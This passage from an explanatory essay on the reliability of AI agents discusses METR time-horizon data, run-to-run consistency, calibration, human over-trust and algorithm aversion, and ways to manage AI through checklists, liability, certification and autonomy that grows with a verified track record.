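An average also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or has random lapses. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. METR found that on tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao cites two other findings from METR's data. In 83 per cent of cases, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. Many failures are therefore specific to particular tasks, and another attempt would probably fail too. Tasks also had to be about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter for an agent to have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding four times in a row rather than once. They would have to be four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard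 and the failure rate were constant.

These differences between tasks also make the falling failure rate hard to interpret. Suppose half of all tasks have a high chance of failure per minute and half have a low one, and these chances stay constant throughout a task. Most agents that haven't failed after several hours are doing low-risk tasks, so the average failure rate falls even though no task has become safer. Zhao proves that the usual horizon curves can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

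Tests on short tasks can also overstate how well an agent will do the same steps in a long one. Zhao gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, chains of small steps that required it to look up entries in lists. When the chain was 96 steps long instead of 48, with lists that were longer to match, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists accounted for about half of the drop. The experiment used artificial tasks and small models, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in office work. But it suggests that developers should record whether an agent's work is still correct at fixed checkpoints in long tasks, instead of assuming that reliability on short tasks carries over.

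Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency more directly. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all of five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because the user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways.

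An inconsistent agent would be easier to manage if it could tell users when it had failed. Recent models have become better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matches their success rate more closely on average. But an agent that succeeds at 80 per cent of its tasks and states 80 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet does not help its user decide what to check. On general assistance tasks, models' ability to distinguish their own successes from failures has not clearly improved, and some of the newest models have become worse at it.

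Measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks and on the estimates of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if the human times had a systematic error as large as the differences between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10 per cent, so METR's data are stronger evidence of rapid improvement than of an exact horizon, such as 27 hours, for any agent.

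METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80 per cent success and found that those extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam had to estimate METR horizons from models' scores on a different index. A company still has to test an agent on the company's own work to find out how often it will fail there.

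### Whether human-like mistakes deserve more trust

Some researchers hope to make machines more trustworthy by changing which mistakes they make. In 2017 David Cox, whose team had used brain scans to train image classifiers, argued that people will continue to trust a system that makes the mistakes a person would make. He contrasted such a system with a car's autopilot that failed to notice a white trailer against a bright sky. His claim is about how people react, so it could be true even if human-like mistakes were just as frequent and harmful as strange ones.

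Recent experiments show that people often trust machines too much. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's advice. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, while the others scored 85 per cent. The same year, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often language models' answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

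Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group chose the right category 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

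Once people notice a machine's mistakes, however, they may trust it too little. In experiments published in 2015 by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, participants could bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, in one task about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. This reaction became known as algorithm aversion. It is compatible with the mammogram results, because a plausible wrong suggestion doesn't look like an error to someone who has no feedback.

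Trust also depends on the type of mistake. In 2006 Poornima Madhavan and colleagues asked people to search for targets with the help of an automated aid, which missed easy targets for some participants and only difficult ones for others. People who had seen it miss easy targets trusted it less, disagreed with it more often on difficult searches and performed worse overall. Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux (2024) found a similar pattern with AI. People treated a failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that the system was generally poor, although a machine that fails such a task may still do well on others. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, unhelpful answers reduced trust and later use more when they were less like the answers people expected.

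These results support Cox's prediction, at least for mistakes that users can see, but they do not show that the trust is deserved. Suppose users make 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases on their own. On the same cases, system A would make 40 mistakes, all of them bizarre, and system B would make 80 of the kind people make. If users abandon A because of its bizarre mistakes but keep following B, they end up with 100 mistakes when given A and 80 when given B. Human-like mistakes then lead to a better result, although A deserved more trust. Teaching users to keep following A despite its odd mistakes would have reduced the total to 40.

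Human-like mistakes could make a machine more trustworthy in one way, because reviewers could predict its failures more easily. But this works only if the machine closely resembles people in how it fails. A chatbot that talks like a person but makes mistakes a person wouldn't can lead people to predict its failures wrongly, and Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that a human appearance can backfire for this reason. Reviewers would also still miss the machine's mistakes when they would make the same ones themselves.

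### Licences and certificates

Society already depends on people who make mistakes, and it manages them through training, exams, supervision and the threat of dismissal. A driving test lasts less than an hour, so by the rule of three it proves almost nothing about the next 50 years of driving. Examiners can still rely on it because someone who can park, merge and obey signals almost certainly has the other abilities driving requires.

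That inference depends on the candidate having a roughly human mind, so it is much weaker for a language model. It would be stronger for a faithful emulation of a licensed driver than for any existing system.

Other ways of making people dependable are easier to apply to AI. Surgical teams use checklists to catch omissions such as a forgotten antibiotic. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals introduced a checklist. However, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant drop in deaths when 101 hospitals in Ontario did the same, possibly because staff don't always follow a list that their managers impose. Software can enforce a checklist more strictly. For example, a payment agent could propose a transfer, and a separate program could block it until it has the account number, the amount and a manager's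 approval.

The threat of losing a licence can deter a surgeon from operating carelessly, but a model has no licence or savings to lose, so the law has to act on the companies that build and use it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. Such rulings give companies a reason to test their systems, but they help most when the victim can recognise and prove the mistake.

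A fault in a widely used model can affect patients in thousands of hospitals on the same day, while a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. But a developer can correct every copy of the model at once, and each doctor has to unlearn a habit separately. An update may also introduce a new fault everywhere, so fast correction helps only if somebody tests the update first.

Engineers certify components differently from how examiners license people. They specify what the component must do, under which conditions and how often it may fail, and then collect evidence for that claim. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends such explicit claims because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For example, a test can refute the claim that a classifier finds at least 95 per cent of wrist fractures in adult X-rays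 from a particular type of scanner, whereas the claim that an assistant gives good medical advice is too vague to certify.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. Certifiers therefore also examine how engineers designed, wrote and reviewed the software. In an ordinary program, they can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Nobody can trace requirements to most of the weights in a trained network, so certifiers have to rely more on test results, the training data and safeguards outside the network.

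US rules for medical devices show how certification can adapt to systems that keep learning. In December 2024 the Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on what it calls a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer that seeks approval for an AI device can describe in advance:

- which changes it intends to make to the model
- how it will develop and test each change, and what results the new version must achieve
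- what benefits and risks the changes could bring, and how it will control the risks

If the agency approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it could retrain the fracture classifier for a second type of scanner, provided the new version still found 95 per cent of fractures in a fresh set of images. A change outside the plan, such as extending the device to children, would generally need a new review. The guidance addresses the problem that an old test doesn't cover a new version, but the strength of the evidence still depends on the quality of the test images.

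Certification is the better approach for a learned system with a narrow job, because it ties trust to a particular version, task and set of conditions. It is harder to apply to systems with wider jobs, such as general assistants, because nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use them, and any test covers only a small sample. For these systems, it makes more sense to extend trust as organisations do with new employees, who begin with supervised work and receive more authority as their record grows. But a new version of a system is in some ways a new employee, so part of that authority has to depend on a new record.

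Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with a system's autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to a programmer who reviews its code before running it. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds unattended. In the customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation. A company could start by letting the agent draft refunds for an employee to approve. After 3,000 drafts without a serious error, the company would have evidence that the agent's serious-error rate is below about one in a thousand for that version and that kind of customer. Whether that rate is good enough depends on how much a wrong refund costs and how easily the company can reverse it.
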